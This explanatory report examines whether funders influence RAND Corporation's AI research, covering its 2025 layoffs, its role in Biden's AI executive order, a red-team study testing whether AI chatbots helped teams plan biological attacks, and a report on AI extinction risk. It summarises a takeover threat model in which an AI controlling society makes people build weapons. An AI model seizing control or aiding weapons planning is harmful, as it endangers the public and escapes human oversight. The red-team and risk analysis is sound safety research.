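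RAND cut its staff three weeks after FY2025 ended. Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, a repost of a news story, dates the cuts to 21 October 2025. InfluenceWatch reports that RAND laid off 192 people across its offices worldwide. The notice RAND filed with the state of California, reproduced in LayoffTracker's *RAND Corp*, shows that 73 of them worked in Santa Monica and that their jobs ended on 2 November.

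RAND laid off 73 of its about 800 employees at the Santa Monica headquarters, or about one in eleven. InfluenceWatch describes the 73 as nearly a third of the staff working there, but that is true only if you count just the 225 or so people in the building on an average day.

RAND's spokesman, Jeremy Rawitch, at first confirmed the layoffs without explaining them, according to Briefly. InfluenceWatch, drawing on a local news report, writes that RAND said it wanted to return to "staffing levels of a few years ago" and that research would continue without interruption. RAND's financial accounts fit that explanation fairly well. If the people who left cost as much as the average employee, cutting 11 percent of staff would save about $42 million a year, close to the $43.6 million rise in staff costs in FY2025.

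Federal budget cuts may have contributed to the layoffs, since RAND depends so heavily on federal agencies. But in the accounts it completed in April 2026, RAND wrote that it did not expect any significant contract terminations. Contract work also fell by much less than costs grew. The main reason seems to be that RAND hired faster than its clients were buying research. None of the reports breaks the layoffs down by research division, so it is unclear whether the AI staff were spared.

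RAND was also trying to get more value from its headquarters. In August 2025, Santa Monica's city council agreed to let RAND lease or sell the building, which was designed for about 1,150 employees. RAND still owed $85.3 million on the bonds that paid for the building's construction.

The April 2026 accounts do not mention the layoffs, even in the note on events after the end of the year. In that note, RAND reports only money moving in and out of investment funds. If RAND keeps to its recent timetable, it will publish the FY2026 accounts in the first half of 2027. Those accounts will be the first to show how much the layoffs saved and how much of the promised $49.5 million donors have paid.

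## How to judge whether funders steer the research

A funder could influence which questions RAND studies, what its researchers find, and what governments do with the findings. Funders clearly do influence the choice of questions. RAND staff also helped shape a US executive order on AI in a year when RAND took millions from a donor with strong views on the subject. Searches found no evidence that a donor has changed a finding, but outsiders have little access to the information that would reveal such a change.

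### What RAND's two claims leave open

RAND says its topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests" and its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever the sponsor is. Both statements can be true, because an agency can ask whether its programme works and researchers can honestly answer no.

The first statement doesn't cover topics that nobody paid RAND to study. Matheny gave an example in the second half of his 2023 interview, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023). He said RAND did a lot of military analysis of China, but there was much less federal money for understanding China's bureaucracy. He thought RAND's most important Cold War research on the Soviet Union had been about that sort of question. RAND's military studies, however sound, can't fill this gap in research on China's bureaucracy.

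The second statement covers how researchers answer a question, but not who chose the question or the researchers. Matheny spent part of Open Philanthropy's October 2023 gift on China studies, so he seems to have had real discretion over the money. But he and the funder already had interests in common, so it would have had no need to give him instructions. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the gift. Matheny had told Schneider that June that if he had a year to run his own research team, he would study guardrails for AI and synthetic biology comparable to those on nuclear technology.

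### The dispute over Biden's executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies with the most advanced AI systems to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government. That December, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on RAND's role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the commerce committee, drew on the article in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

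The critics' case starts with the $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 for work on risks from AI. Cruz cited this figure, and it matches the funder's own pages. He also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, which is wrong, although its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, did have a stake in Anthropic. He was a major investor in its first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Searches found no direct reply from Open Philanthropy to the critics. The closest is its statement that Matheny could spend the money as he chose.

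Cruz then turned to personal ties. He wrote that Matheny was one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic, and that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Matheny was also on the board of the Horizon Institute, which Open Philanthropy funds and which places AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Cruz's source for the Anthropic trust was a year-old announcement, which is evidence that Matheny was a member shortly before the order, but not that he still was when Cruz wrote.

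According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and others gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with the testing and reporting rules. VentureBeat identifies the scientist as Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House. Cruz also said the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. RAND's and Politico's accounts differ mainly in how much RAND contributed, but in both, RAND affected federal policy.

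Finally, Cruz argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies. This is the weakest part of the case. The testing rules applied to the leading developers, so those companies would have gained only if the rules burdened smaller rivals more. Cruz offered no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for any provision. The timing also weakens his argument, because Matheny gave Congress his AI recommendations in March 2023, a month before the earliest Open Philanthropy gift to RAND that searches found.

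The relationship was older than that gift, though. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Georgetown centre that Matheny founded, according to the Washington Examiner. The newspaper also points out that donors often back people who already agree with them, which is probably what happened at RAND. If so, Open Philanthropy changed nobody's mind, but its money still gave one side of a policy debate more staff and more access to government.

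On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House science committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with a related concern about its new US AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, presents the letter as a call for care in funding research. DailyAI's news story *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) links the letter to RAND. Because members of both parties signed it, the letter is harder to dismiss as partisan than Cruz's, in which he also accused RAND of helping the government to censor Americans.

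President Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quoted, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Trump later signed his own order on AI and cybersecurity. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as largely extending existing industry practice to more federal agencies.

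The argument about Matheny continued after Biden's order ended. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner used government documents to revisit his White House years, when he brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the Georgetown centre to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff."

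### What RAND's safeguards cover

RAND's *Research Integrity* lists its main safeguards: quality checks on research, training and screening for conflicts of interest, mandatory disclosure, and publication of who funded each study. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, last revised in 2022, tell research teams to report their sources of support, methods and limitations as fully as feasible. RAND also says on its campaign site that experts inside and outside the organisation review its work.

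RAND's conflict-of-interest rules deal mostly with individuals. Its *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* requires all staff to take training and report their interests. That could catch a researcher who owns shares in a company under study. It is much less useful when a whole research centre depends on a few donors and nobody there has a personal stake.

RAND's disclosure of funding has improved, judging by two reports on AI and biology. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) attributed its funding to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and named no donor. It also thanked Matheny for emphasising the importance of research on AI and biological risks. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) named seven sources of gifts, including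 Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, but gave no amounts. It stated that clients, donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", but readers have no way to test this.

Readers can partly check the peer review. Mouton and colleagues thanked four experts for peer reviews or detailed comments. Three had positions at RAND, two of them as adjuncts with main jobs elsewhere. The fourth was a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon. Readers can look them up and judge their expertise, but can't see what the reviewers objected to or what the authors changed in response.

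### Government sponsors

Federal agencies pay RAND far more than donors do, so the same questions apply even more to them. An agency also usually commissions a particular study instead of leaving the choice to RAND's president, and it can specify how the work will be used. In a contract that Cruz criticised, the Department of Homeland Security hired RAND in June 2022, without competition, to develop a research agenda on false and misleading information that would support the department's programmes against it.

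Agencies also have more say over how a study is used, because the sponsor is often the body that would act on it. An official can promote a study that helps the agency's budget and ignore one that doesn't. RAND's researchers sometimes give sponsors bad news, as they did over the Army's aircraft, but outsiders can't check the findings of classified work.

Having many federal sponsors gives RAND some protection against pressure from any one of them. The largest federal category on its funders page, the Secretary of War's office and other national security agencies, supplied only about 17 percent of income, so RAND could survive offending one agency. RAND CAST might find it harder to replace a major donor.

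### The biological red-team study

If donors who fear an AI catastrophe were steering RAND's findings, its research would tend to exaggerate the danger. The 2024 report by Mouton and colleagues did the opposite. They ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attackers, to test whether AI chatbots helped people plan a biological attack.

The main experiment had 12 teams of three people. Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams. For each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and the other two could also use one of two unnamed AI models. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's "viability" combined its biological and operational scores in a way that penalised weakness in either.

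| Access | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and model A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both AI groups combined | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI access had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of these came close. No team, with or without AI, produced a plan that the experts rated satisfactory. Scores varied widely among three extra teams with different skills, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

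The experiment had so few teams that it could have detected only a large effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the result is compatible with AI making plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The experiment also used models from summer 2023 and covered planning but not laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

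RAND publicised the result more confidently than that. Its newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), led with the study. Walsh (2024), discussing the limits of such research in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted the conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state actors, a claim that a study of twelve teams can't establish.

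RAND overstated a reassuring result three months after Biden signed an executive order, which RAND staff had helped shape, that treated AI-assisted weapons as a serious danger. This is good evidence that donors don't control RAND's findings. The evidence would be stronger if the report named its donors, since readers can't tell whether Open Philanthropy paid for it. AI companies, which had more reason to welcome the result, provided access to the models.

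### What RAND has found since

Later RAND work is more worrying. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey concluded from conversations with three 2024 models that AI could already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon. They presented the first version, in June 2025, as a challenge to claims that the risk was minimal. Their method had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the models add to what a person could find without them. RAND published the paper in its "expert insights" series, not as a research report. It describes the series as perspectives on policy issues.

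In June 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that AI agents could do many of the first steps in using specialised biology software, though not reliably. They thought this could lower the expertise that misuse requires. That August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many standard tests no longer revealed much about new models, and that recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

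RAND's researchers don't all sound equally alarmed. Steph Guerra, lead author of another August 2026 report, proposed nine ways to prevent AI-assisted attacks but said "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

RAND's findings became more worrying as donors gave more for AI work, but AI models also became far more capable over that time. Either could explain the change, and the models' progress seems enough to explain it. Outside research offers only a limited check. In one review, Hooker, of the AI company Cohere's research lab, and co-authors judged the available studies immature and often speculative, and found little sign of an immediate risk from the models of the time. Cohere sells AI models, so some of the reviewers also had an interest in the answer.

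### The extinction report

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained his scepticism in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, calling pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than "AI doom". According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the report concluded that AI could conceivably cause human extinction but that this would be extremely difficult. Nuclear war and climate change were unlikely routes, and pandemics were a bigger threat. Vermeer opposed shutting down AI research but favoured stronger safety measures.

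The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, disputed this. It argued that an AI that had taken control of society could take as long as it liked to make people build weapons or turn on one another, so it would not need one sudden, perfect attack. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI could take control at all, which an analysis of ways to kill everyone doesn't settle.

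Vermeer's scepticism also differs from the views of RAND's president, Matheny, who had told Schneider and Hauser that he found it "pretty stunning" how many leading AI researchers agreed that AI posed a risk of extinction. RAND published the sceptical report anyway, which suggests that its researchers can disagree with the president in public.

### Why a few cases cannot settle the matter

These are a few studies that attracted attention, and readers see only what RAND published. A donor's influence might instead affect which proposals RAND funds or which drafts it drops. Findings that please a donor may still be correct, and RAND could publish one that displeases a donor while facing pressure on other projects.

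A fair test would need a list of all RAND's AI projects, including unfinished ones, with each project's funder, original question and result. Researchers could then compare projects on similar questions that used AI models of the same age but had different funders. Searches found no such list. RAND could start one with CAST, whose donors it already names.
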